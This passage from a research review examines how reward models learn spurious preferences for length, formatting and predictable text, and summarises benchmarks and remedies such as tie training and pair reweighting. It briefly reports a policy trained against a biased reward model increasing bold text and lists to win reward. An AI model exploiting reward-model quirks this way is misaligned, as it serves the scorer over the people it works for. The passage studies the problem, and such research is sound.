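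Stopping training early has a similar effect. In the second row, the initial push on length is half as large as the push on quality. If training uses small steps, the weight on length rises to about 0.038, when the weight on quality is 0.123, and then falls back to zero. A model stopped early in the rise would still reject the better short answer. Moya and colleagues saw a comparable rise and fall in a simulation with 10,000 pairs whose labels depended only on core features. After 15,000 steps, the spurious weights were slowly falling but still above the predicted level. Even the usual single pass through the preference data can include thousands of steps, so it is unclear how often reward model training ends during the rise.

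A third possibility is that the reward model can't measure quality well. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, where checking an answer requires working through the symbols. A reward model that does this poorly relies instead on how detailed the solution is.

A reward model can learn to reward length even if every label in its training data is sound. The second row's labels, for example, depend only on quality. Suppose the linear formula is fitted to those labels with a noisy measure of quality, half of whose variation is unrelated to quality. The best weights are then 0.121 on the noisy measure and 0.057 on length. Length gets weight because it contains information about quality that the noisy measure misses. On pairs where the better answer is 1 higher on quality and 3 shorter, the average score gap is −0.086, so the model usually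 scores the worse answer higher.

Finally, the data may never separate a feature that makes an answer better from one that does not. Moya and colleagues built a small reward-learning example in which two answers that differ in one core feature always differ in the spurious feature too. Every pair changes both weights by the same amount, so if the weights start at zero, training leaves them equal.

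### Why more data from the same source does not help

The best weights depend on averages over the source of the training pairs. More pairs from that source give better estimates of the same averages, so the weights get closer to the same values. If those values are (0.2, 0.1), a million extra pairs will not move the 0.1 closer to zero.

Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall on new pairs into two parts. The estimation error comes from the limited sample and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training pairs. The shift error is the difference between the best weights for the training source and the best weights for the new pairs, and it stays the same however large the training set becomes.

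When only the spurious feature's average changes, the change in the model's average log-likelihood is approximately:

(β / 2) × w_l × (new mean length difference − training mean length difference)

The weight on length does no harm while the mean length difference stays the same, so held-out pairs from the same source don't reveal the problem. Suppose the (0.2, 0.1) model is applied to a new source where preferred responses are shorter by 0.05 on average instead of longer by 0.05. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses falls from 0.025 to 0.015. If the mean length difference in the new source is zero, length no longer shifts the average gap, but it still adds noise to every comparison.

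The only general solution is to change the averages, for example by adding pairs in which length and quality vary separately. Tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose, works this way.

They tested the prediction in three settings. In the linear setting, the training sets ranged from 200 to 50,000 pairs, and the labels depended only on core features that had a correlation of 0.75 with the spurious ones. With more data, accuracy improved slightly on new pairs from the same source, but it levelled off just below 50% on pairs where the spurious features had changed sign.

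This result is stronger than expected from the algebra, since labels of this kind should leave the spurious weights near zero. The researchers limited the total size of the weights, which acts like a ridge penalty and could make the model rely somewhat on the spurious features. But that limit alone should not push accuracy below chance.

In the second setting, a small neural network learned from inputs that scrambled core and spurious features together. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, its accuracy was about 25%, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not fix this. By design, one spurious feature tracked quality very closely during training and the core features were much noisier, so any method that predicted the labels well would have used that spurious feature.

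In the third setting, the researchers used DPO to train a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 5,000 comparisons between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and the amenities the traveller needed determined which hotel was labelled better. Street number, floor number, building age, lobby size and several other details had no effect on the label, but in training they had a 0.99 correlation with the hotel's true value.

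The trained model chose the better hotel in 92% of new comparisons of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant details no longer matched the hotel's value and to 64% when the match was reversed.

The labels in the hotel test were correct by construction, so the model must have picked up the irrelevant details because they helped it predict correct labels. But those details correlated with the labels far more strongly than length correlates with preference in real data. Some of them, such as a recent renovation, also matter to people choosing a hotel, and the language model may have associated them with quality before this training. The model still chose correctly more often than not when the correlation was reversed, so it had also learned a good deal about what made a hotel better.

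### Why easy features come first

A weighted sum takes quality and length as given numbers, but a language model has to learn to compute them, and length is much easier to detect than a wrong step in a proof. Two ideas from research on image classifiers and other small networks suggest that this difference in difficulty matters.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest features that solve a task and neglect harder ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simplest feature, though any of them would have worked. Scrambling that feature reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all the others left their performance perfect. The result was the same with one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

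In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this for networks with a single hidden layer. If a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate the two classes, the network depends mainly on the one direction that separates them, even if many complex features could have made it more robust.

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for this neglect. Once a network has learned one feature well enough to classify an example, that example has little further effect on training, and its other features go unlearned. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow straight gap between the classes, the network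 used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

The paper also proves that strengthening one feature can reduce what the network learns about another. The proof covers a simplified network with two classes and two interacting features, trained with the same logistic loss that reward models use.

The same can happen in a reward model. If length alone puts the preferred response 3 points ahead, the training signal from that pair is about a tenth of what it would be with equal scores, so the model learns little about correctness from it.

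The weight a feature gets also depends on how common it is. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term "gradient starvation", found that frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Length differs in almost every preference pair, while a factual error may distinguish the two responses in only a few.

In preference data, unlike in these experiments, no simple feature predicts the labels perfectly. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of pairs and length has the same effect in all of them. The best-fitting length bonus is then about 0.4 points. This bonus reduces the push from 0.5 to 0.4 in pairs where the longer response wins, which leaves four-fifths of it for learning other features, and raises the push to 0.6 in pairs where the shorter response wins. Under these conditions, length can't remove all of the push to learn other features.

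Gradient starvation could be more severe in parts of a dataset where length predicts the label almost perfectly. That would fit Singhal and colleagues' finding that their reward models' most confident errors followed length, but none of these studies traced how a reward model learns individual features.

A network might also use a spurious feature for geometric reasons, even when core features are sufficient. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) considers the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap, on training data where most examples fit the spurious pattern and a minority contradict it. If separating the minority with core features takes much smaller weights than separating the whole dataset with them, the widest gap comes from using the spurious feature for the majority and core features for the exceptions,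 which requires a substantial weight on the spurious feature.

It is unclear whether longer training would help a neural reward model as it helps the linear one in the second row of the table. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) found that simplicity bias grew stronger late in training on one type of data. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to unfamiliar data.

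*Gradient Starvation* points out that relying on an easy feature and ignoring weaker ones protects a network from overfitting if the same feature dominates in training and in use. For a reward model that relies on length, this benefit would show up on held-out pairs but disappear once the connection between length and quality changed.

### How a rare feature can gain a large weight

The balance equation implies that a feature can get a large weight even if it appears in few responses. If the other features are unrelated to it, a feature's weight depends on the ratio of its mean difference to its second moment. Pairs in which neither response has the feature add nothing to either number. The weight therefore depends on how often the response with the feature wins when only one of the two has it, however few such pairs there are.

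Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) provide data for a rough check in *From Lists to Emojis*. They counted formatting and style features in 700,000 preference pairs and tested FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a reward model trained on that collection. For each feature, they removed it from 200 responses that had it, so that the two versions of each response were otherwise identical. The table shows how common each feature was in the training data and how often the reward model chose the version that had it, with ties counted as half.

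| Feature | Share of preferred responses | Share of rejected responses | Version with the feature chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model favoured all four features that were more common in preferred responses and disfavoured the two that were less common. Emojis appeared in about 1 in 200 responses, yet the reward model chose the version without them 85% of the time. As in the earlier tests with nearly identical pairs, these percentages don't show how strong the preference is.

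The pattern does not hold everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also tested Zephyr-Beta, a chat model trained with DPO on a dataset called UltraFeedback. In their figures, the model's biases match the direction of its training data for only two of the six features, although they describe the biases as consistent with that data. For example, exclamation marks were slightly less common in preferred responses, but Zephyr-Beta chose the version with them 72% of the time. Correlation with other features could reverse a preference in this way, as it does in the bottom row of the earlier table, but they did not test that explanation.

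A controlled experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed pairs containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, then added a small number of pairs in which the responses differed only in the format being tested and the label always favoured the formatted one. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each mixture for one epoch.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
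|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The linear formula explains why so few can be enough. Suppose a share s of the pairs differ by 1 in the feature, the response with the feature always wins them, and no other pair differs in it. The mean difference and the second moment are then both s, so the weight is 2 for any s. A weight of 2 is too large for the approximation to be accurate, and training on the true logistic loss would keep raising it, because the response with the feature never loses. The share of biased pairs affects how fast the weight grows, which fits the steady increase in the table after a single pass.

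The experiment is an extreme case because the researchers had removed all the pairs that might have counteracted the new preference. Ordinary data usually contain some pairs in which the plainer response wins, and these would limit the weight. With 200 test pairs, the 57.5% figure for bold text is only just distinguishable from chance, so it doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that removing a format from the data leaves a bias behind.

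The implanted preferences carried over to policies. The researchers used a reward model with both biases to train a policy that initially used relatively little bold text and few lists. Its use of both increased, and increased more when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score, as in PPO or repeated rounds of DPO, than when it learned from a single fixed batch. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the policy used these formats about as much as one trained on all 60,000 prompts at once. Later rounds increased their use further, because the policy could generate more of what the reward model had favoured in the previous round.

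## What happens when unseen pairs break the old pattern?

Detecting a reward model's reliance on a spurious feature requires test pairs in which the feature no longer correlates with quality. Held-out pairs can't reveal this reliance because they keep the correlation.

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) assembles 69 distribution shifts of this and other kinds. For each shift, the researchers train a reward model on a source dataset and test it on a target dataset. They expected that people would be unable to judge some of the work of future AI systems. Developers might then train reward models only on tasks people can check, and hope the training carries over to the rest. Nobody can directly measure whether it does, so the researchers looked for loosely similar shifts they could measure.

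### Large shifts and planted traps

The main reward model was LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. The source datasets were small, at about 650 pairs. ChatGPT wrote all or part of most datasets, and a student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with 94% of the labels.

Six of the eight categories contain shifts that are merely large, such as from easy problems to hard ones or from one subject to another. The other two contain what Clymer and colleagues call probing shifts, where a shortcut that works on the source gives the wrong answer on the target.

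A model may score low on the target only because it lacks knowledge of the subject. The researchers therefore also trained the model on the target, or on a version of it without giveaway cues, and treated the resulting accuracy as its capability. This accuracy was close to 100% on most shifts. They also used a baseline with no preference training, which picks the response that is more predictable to the language model. Predictability is usually measured by perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text.

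The reward model still performed well after most of the large shifts. After training on Python problems, it chose the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time (the paper's appendix gives 90%). After training on easy Raven's matrices, a kind of pattern puzzle, it chose correctly on 75% of much harder ones. After training on normal Python, it reached 96% of its capability on problems in a version of Python with altered syntax.

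Standard fine-tuning did far worse on the probing shifts, averaging only 3 percentage points above random guessing in the paper, compared with 31 on the large shifts. Both figures are expressed as a share of capability.

### When the longer answer becomes the better one

One probing shift tests length directly. The source and target datasets both consist of general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. The better response is always the shorter one in the source and always the longer one in the target.

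Clymer and colleagues report that the reward model did exactly as well as the baseline, while random guessing beat both by 52% of capability. If guessing is right half the time, the reward model must have been right on almost none of the target pairs. It had learned to prefer shorter responses, and it kept choosing them when they were wrong.

Length may not fully explain the mistakes. By the same arithmetic, the baseline was also wrong nearly every time, so the shorter response must usually also have been the more predictable text. A reward model that favoured predictable text would have made the same mistakes.

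The researchers replaced some source pairs with target pairs and trained the reward model again. On most shifts, six target pairs among 650 were enough to change the outcome completely. But on the length shift, the reward model kept choosing shorter responses even when 10% of its training pairs contradicted that pattern.

The reward model's training loss still fell to nearly zero. A reward model that used only length could not have achieved this, because a rule that is right on 90% of pairs leaves an average loss of at least 0.33. The model must have fitted the exceptions in some other way. Clymer and colleagues suspect that it memorised them before it stopped using the rule. Memorising is easy with so few pairs, but it would be harder for a reward model trained on a single pass through a large dataset.

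The shift also runs in the opposite direction to the length imbalance in most preference data. The result is evidence that a reward model can learn a length rule in either direction and apply it where it fails. It doesn't show that ordinary preference data would produce a rule this rigid, because length predicted every label in the source data and is a far less reliable predictor in ordinary data.

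### When the instruction asks for a bad answer

Other probing shifts test whether the reward model has learned to check that a response follows the instruction. The table shows six results from the paper's appendix. In each case, the model was trained on a narrow subject and then tested on pairs designed to mislead it. The last two columns give the accuracy of the predictability baseline and the model's capability.

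| Training pairs | Test pairs | Reward model | Baseline | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history questions | Instructions to be unhelpful | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Python problems | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Maths problems | Instructions with a reward on offer for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
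| Python problems | Questions about common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Pattern puzzles | A test of sycophancy | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

When an instruction asked for an unhelpful response, the reward model still scored the helpful one higher in about seven cases out of eight. Training on such instructions raised its accuracy to 100%, so it was capable of distinguishing the two.

Broader training did not solve the problem. For the science questions, Clymer and colleagues also trained a reward model on a mixture of Alpaca instructions and multiple-choice exam questions. It did worse than the baseline by 9% of capability, which works out to an accuracy of about 10%. When the instruction asked for a wrong answer, the model picked the correct one about nine times out of ten.

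These errors are the opposite of what the compliance heuristic would produce. A rule that favours whatever the user asked for would have scored well by choosing the unhelpful or wrong response the user requested. In ordinary data, a response that follows the instruction is nearly always helpful and correct too, so the labels don't separate these properties. The reward model seems to have learned to favour helpfulness and correctness. A reward model can therefore prefer responses that attempt a task, as in the earlier sections, without generally preferring responses that obey instructions.

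One shift does test the heuristic itself, by training reward models on ordinary chat and testing them on requests for help with something illegal, where the better response declines. Clymer and colleagues plot the result but do not give the number in their tables. The shift's absence from the 15 difficult ones they selected for their benchmark does not show that models succeeded on it, because the test with unhelpful instructions is also absent. The better evidence is still from the helpfulness-only reward models of Bai and colleagues, which did worse than chance on harmful requests.

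The reward offered in the fourth row is typically $100. In a simplified example, the user asks for an animal that barks and says the answer should not be in capitals, even though capitals would earn the money. Clymer and colleagues write that their reward models preferred blatantly disobedient responses in such cases. An accuracy of 46% means that the model preferred the disobedient response slightly more than half the time, which is close to chance rather than a consistent preference.

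On the sycophancy test, training on pattern puzzles gave a score of 94%. Training on the mixture of Alpaca instructions and exam questions gave about 42%, below the baseline, even though that mixture looks far more like a conversation with a user.

### Do reward models just prefer likely text?

A reward model tended to do well on the same targets as the predictability baseline, with a correlation of 0.7, and to make mistakes on the same pairs. The two made the same choice on 70% of target pairs, while the reward model picked the better response on only 66%. The reward model's choices therefore matched the more likely text slightly more often than they matched the response that followed the instruction.

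This is odd, because a reward model isn't designed to favour likely text. Its final layer starts with random weights, and swapping the labels in training would reverse its preferences. The difficulty of some targets doesn't explain the result either, since capability was high almost everywhere and barely correlated with accuracy.

Clymer and colleagues considered whether low perplexity was a spurious feature. Bad responses are often harder to predict because there are many more ways to get an answer wrong than right. In the source datasets, the more predictable response was the better one in 78% of pairs for the large shifts and 67% for the probing shifts, so a reward model could have learned to rely on predictability.

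If the models had learned from perplexity, they should have shared more mistakes with the baseline when predictability was a better guide to the source labels. This relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.2. The researchers then trained on sources where the more predictable response was usually the worse one. A model that had learned from perplexity should have favoured unpredictable text, and its accuracy should have fallen where the baseline's rose. Instead, the relationship disappeared. The test was not decisive, because many of these sources were narrow enough for a model to succeed by spotting a few recurring words.

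Clymer and colleagues' other explanation is that a language model most readily detects features that were common in its pretraining text. Internet text contains many helpful and agreeable people, as well as many who share popular misconceptions. A reward model might learn to recognise these kinds of writers without measuring perplexity. They call their evidence for this weak, and the idea is hard to test without knowing which features the model uses.

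### Size and source accuracy as poor guides

The study compared four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy improved with model size on the large shifts but not, on average, on the probing shifts, where the larger models also shared more of their mistakes with the baseline.

One reading is that a larger model is better at detecting whichever feature it has learned to use. That helps when the feature still goes with the right answer and has no effect otherwise. Across shifts, the 13-billion-parameter model's results had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest model's, so the failures could at least be predicted from a smaller model. However, the comparison covers only one order of magnitude in model size, so it is weak evidence about models far larger than LLaMA-30B.

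High accuracy on familiar pairs also didn't reliably predict success on shifted ones. Clymer and colleagues compared several ways of adapting LLaMA-30B on their 15 hardest shifts. Standard LoRA fine-tuning had the highest accuracy of any method on new pairs from the training distribution, at 94%. On shifted pairs, it beat the baseline by only 8% of capability, out of a possible 48%.

A method called Mass Mean Shift did better under shift, although it was only 86% accurate on familiar pairs. It finds the average difference between the model's internal activations for good and bad responses, and uses that difference to judge new pairs. It beat the baseline by 15%. On the length shift, it was right about 60% of the time, while fine-tuning was almost always wrong. But its accuracy was at or near chance on six of the 15 shifts, and no method was consistently the best.

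These results come from pairs with one plainly good and one plainly bad response. The capability figures show that a LLaMA-30B reward model could usually tell them apart, so its failures came from what it had learned to reward. The results don't measure how often a reward model would encounter such misleading pairs in use.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A new pair can differ from the training data in its prompt, its responses or both. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested these cases separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used an OpenAssistant reward model trained on English summaries and translated the article, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

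| Article | Summaries | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy over three times as much as translating the article did. Machine translation may have obscured some real differences between the summaries, which would explain part of the drop.

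The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the articles, at rates from a few per cent upwards. Even when an article was entirely random, accuracy fell less than they had expected. A summary can't be checked against random words, so the remaining accuracy must have come from features of the summaries alone, such as fluency, detail or length.

Lightly damaged summaries produced the most misleading scores, because accuracy fell quickly while the reward model's confidence hardly changed. With heavier damage, confidence fell to match accuracy, although the original labels may no longer apply to text that badly scrambled. During reinforcement learning, a policy moves away from its starting point gradually, so many of its responses could fall in the range where the reward model's accuracy has dropped but its confidence has not.

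Two reward models can also be about equally accurate on pairs like their training data but differ on pairs from other datasets. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces, which score responses using the trained policy's own probabilities. They trained both kinds on one preference dataset and tested them on five others. On held-out pairs from the training source, the ordinary model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons between the two, nearly a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit models were three percentage points less accurate on average and seven at worst.

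The ordinary model also kept its lead when the researchers changed only the prompts or only the responses. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same people labelling both sets of summaries. To change the responses, they kept the prompts and had a newer Llama model write the answers.

Reward models that judge answers about images show the largest drop in accuracy. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such models separately on each of three datasets and tested every model on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on data from the same dataset and 68.1% on data from the other two. A model trained on POVID, one of the three datasets, scored 100% on POVID but only 47.8% on the dataset where it did worst.

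The models had learned to judge answers mostly from the text. When Li and colleagues removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy on familiar data fell by only 1.2 points. POVID's rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted. Those details often have nothing to do with the question, so a model can spot them without seeing the image.

Length also helped predict the preferred answer, but the direction differed between datasets. The preferred answer was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs but in 67.8% of those in RLHF-V, another of the three datasets, so a length rule learned from one would usually pick the wrong answer in the other. The text-only models stayed almost as accurate on familiar test pairs after the researchers balanced those pairs for length, so there were other cues to use.

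To see whether the shortcuts caused the failures, Li and colleagues divided the shifted pairs by whether a text-only model had judged them correctly. Models given the images did 39.5 points worse, on average, on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may be harder, which would widen the gap without any shortcut.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026) reports the same split in strong models trained on preference labels from a weaker one. The strong models could look successful on familiar pairs and still fail on other preference datasets. The study found signs that training had shifted the models towards features specific to the source.

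### Rewriting the pairs of a benchmark

Comparing datasets means comparing text that differs in many ways at once. A more controlled test is to alter the text of a benchmark that reward models do well on, while keeping the right answer the same.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such alterations to RewardBench, on which the best reward models had scored 95%. Some were natural, such as paraphrases, typos or translation into Spanish and back. Others were artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks to each side of the text. Most changed both responses in the same way, so even a model that scores odd formatting lower should have ranked them in the same order.

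Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, often falling below chance. Large models were no more robust than small ones. The most accurate of the seven conventional reward models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

The maths problems accidentally contained a spurious feature. In every pair, the correct solution put its final answer in a box, and the wrong one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in one case. Part of the original accuracy evidently came from relying on the box, but a model that is still right 73% of the time must also be using something else.

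They also trained their own reward model in the standard way. The table breaks down its losses by benchmark section, and the last column gives the loss from paraphrasing alone, in percentage points.

| Section | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Loss from paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

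Paraphrases did much less damage than the average alteration except on safety, where they did more. Outside safety, the overall losses therefore overstate what ordinary rewording would do. The model's training data contained no explicit safety examples, and the model may have been recognising refusals by their stock phrases, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Setting style against correctness

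*RM-Bench* comes closest to testing the length heuristic on realistic answers. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response in most pairs, so a reward model can't pick the right one by recognising the better writer. In the chat section, the wrong response is a right one with factual errors inserted. Each response comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings and other Markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the right response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons.

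Three of the nine comparisons are hard because the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In the chat section, the correct answer can be about 40 tokens long and the wrong one nearly 500. A leading reward model from the Skywork series got 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, so style slightly outweighed correctness for that model. Always choosing the more elaborate answer would have scored zero. Across all nine comparisons, the best models reached about 70%, and one with 340 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion.

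A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong version's score to 4.66. The remark added only 0.19 points, but that was enough to put the wrong version ahead because the error had lowered the score by just 0.01.

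Models trained with DPO did better on this benchmark than conventional reward models, but Lin and colleagues found the reverse when they moved between datasets. The studies used different models and kinds of shift, and a method that works under one kind of shift may not work under another.

The safety section could help separate length from compliance. It has 284 harmful requests, where the wrong response complies, and 157 harmless ones, where the wrong response refuses. In the hard comparisons, the wrong response is also longer. Favouring length or compliance therefore leads to the same error on harmful requests, but on harmless requests only favouring length does. A reward model that fails only on the harmful requests probably favours compliance, and one that fails on both probably favours length.

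RM-Bench is still in regular use. *Patterning in Practice* relied on it in September 2026, and *RightDiff* (2026) used it in November alongside the original RewardBench, because the older benchmark rarely exposes when a reward model favours style or misses small errors.

In a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), the right style depends on the prompt. Each item has four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a separate request for each one. With two paraphrases of every request, each item has 12 prompts. A reward model that always prefers long or heavily formatted answers can't succeed here, because the correct response changes with the request.

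The highest score among the models listed was 70.0, for a second-generation Skywork model. Of two Skywork models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, the newer scored 68.0 and the older 64.7. Both did worst on reasoning prompts and best on chat or safety. The gain is small, and even the newest of these reward models often fails to adjust when a user asks for a different kind of answer.

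## What removes these preferences from a reward model, and at what cost?

Developers can try to remove these preferences by changing the training pairs, giving length its own score inside the reward model, correcting the scores after training, or editing the reward model's internal activations. Most remedies target length, which a program can measure. Fewer target sycophancy or compliance, where the right score depends on whether the user is mistaken or the request is harmful.

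An early remedy was to discard pairs until length no longer predicted the label, which lowered the accuracy of Singhal and colleagues' reward models by up to nine points. Newer methods add pairs or change how much each one counts.

### Rewriting answers to the same length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, test whether a reward model prefers a long answer to a short one because of its length. They have GPT-4o-mini shorten the long answer to about the length of the short one, or lengthen the short one to match the long one, without changing the meaning. If the reward model's choice switches in more than half of the comparisons with these rewrites, they conclude that length caused the original preference. They flagged 47% of about 50,000 pairs this way.

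Kim and colleagues then used the flagged pairs to build two kinds of training pair. The first pairs the shortened A with B, which is labelled as better. The second pairs the original A, labelled as better, with a version of the same length but worse content, such as missing or altered details. They used about 412,000 of these pairs to fine-tune an existing reward model with three billion parameters.

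The test for length bias used votes collected from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The reward model's accuracy on these votes rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Its average score rose from 48.6% to 50.6% on RewardBench and from 25.0% to 27.6% on RewardBench 2.

All three later figures are close to chance. Retraining removed a length preference that had made the model wrong on three-quarters of the Chatbot Arena pairs, but these tests don't show that a better rule replaced it. Retraining also cut the model's accuracy on RewardBench's chat section, its one clear strength, from 71.8% to 49.1%.

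The retrained reward model looks better when judged by the policy it trains. Kim and colleagues trained one policy with the original reward model and one with the retrained version, then compared both with Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval. The second policy's answers were about 45% shorter, but its win rate was higher (32.6% against 28.5%). Its length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers had been equally long, was 37.2%, against 19.0% for the first policy. A reward model with random scores could hardly have produced this gain. The retrained model may have learned to recognise the kinds of damaged content in its training pairs, which RewardBench doesn't specifically test.

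The labels are a weak point because nobody judged whether B was better than the shortened A. The label comes from the change in a reward model's choice, and that change was correct if shortening A removed something useful. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that the rewrites preserved or changed the meaning as intended, but it rejected only about 1% of them.

In the linear model from the section on training, a pair of equally long answers doesn't directly change the length weight. Such pairs can teach a reward model about content, but they don't penalise an existing preference for length.

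### Pairs with no right answer

Tie training adds ties to the ordinary training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, such as a concise answer and a padded version of it. The developer chooses the "preferred" response in each tie by a coin flip.

Because the label is random, the best possible prediction is 50%. A reward model that scores the two responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on the tie. If it scores either the padded or the concise version 1 point higher, its loss averages 0.81 over the two possible labels. Training on ties therefore moves the length weight towards zero, whether the weight is positive or negative.

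The balance equation shows by how much. In the earlier example where length and quality were uncorrelated, the weights were 0.2 on quality and 0.1 on length, and the model rejected a better answer that was 3 units shorter. Suppose ties now make up half of the training data, and the two responses in each tie differ by 2 in length. The new length weight is:

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2²) = 0.02

The quality weight stays at 0.2, so the better short answer now leads by 0.14 instead of trailing by 0.1. In the earlier example where the model had learned to penalise length, the same ties shrink the penalty from −0.133 to −0.021.

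Moya and colleagues tested ties on their invented hotels. Each tie was a pair of hotels of nearly equal value that differed as much as possible in the irrelevant details, and ties made up 70% of the training mixture. The table shows how often the trained language model chose the better hotel.

| Training data | Irrelevant details match the hotel's value | No match | Match reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
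| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The ties did not reduce performance on familiar comparisons, and they removed most of the drop under reversal. The model probably still relied somewhat on the irrelevant details, because a model that ignored them should do about equally well in all three columns.

In their small neural network, accuracy rose from about 25% to 70% when the correlation was reversed, and accuracy on familiar pairs again did not fall. Both experiments used DPO, and the researchers controlled which features were spurious. They say that testing on natural preference data is an important next step.

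Making ties is the hard part. If developers know the spurious feature, they can alter it directly. If they only have a list of suspected features, such as length, tone and formatting, they can rewrite answers to vary each one while preserving the content. Moya and colleagues suggest that developers who don't suspect any particular feature could combine responses from different prompts into pairs that resemble ties, which might alter many spurious features at once. Their experiments with language models covered only the case where the feature is known.

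Some ties are much more useful than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that the push from a tie in a linear model, averaged over both possible labels, is proportional to:

tanh(m / 2) × d

Here m is the gap between the scores the model already gives the two responses, and d is the difference in their spurious features. If m is zero, the tie produces no update. For the same d, a gap of 2 produces an update more than seven times as large as a gap of 0.2 does.

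This suggests that ties can be chosen with little effort by training a model on the ordinary pairs, using it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keeping those with the largest score gaps. When the spurious correlation was reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy on a hotel task, against 74.6% for 500 chosen at random.

Another experiment added more emojis to the safe response in most training pairs. When this correlation was reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties. Both figures cover only reversed correlations, so they don't show whether selecting ties affects accuracy on ordinary pairs.

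Another rule, which needs more computation, also estimates whether each tie pushes the weights in a useful direction. It did about as well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis. Both rules still require knowing the spurious feature, because the researchers used that knowledge to build the candidate ties.

### Reweighting the pairs already collected

*Patterning in Practice* describes a method that needs no new pairs. The researchers trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs, then estimated how giving each pair more weight would affect the model's loss on RM-Bench.

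To estimate how giving a training pair more weight would affect the model, the researchers sampled many slightly altered copies of its parameters and recorded each copy's loss on every training pair and on each part of the benchmark. If copies with lower loss on a particular pair also tend to have lower loss on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, giving that pair more weight should help with those comparisons. The researchers call this estimated effect a susceptibility.

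They then calculated the weights that should raise the loss on easy comparisons, where style favours the right answer, and lower it on hard ones. A weight of 1 leaves a pair unchanged. About 5% of pairs received a negative weight, which they implemented by swapping the labels. They then retrained the model from the start. A second version set separate targets for chat, code, maths, requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

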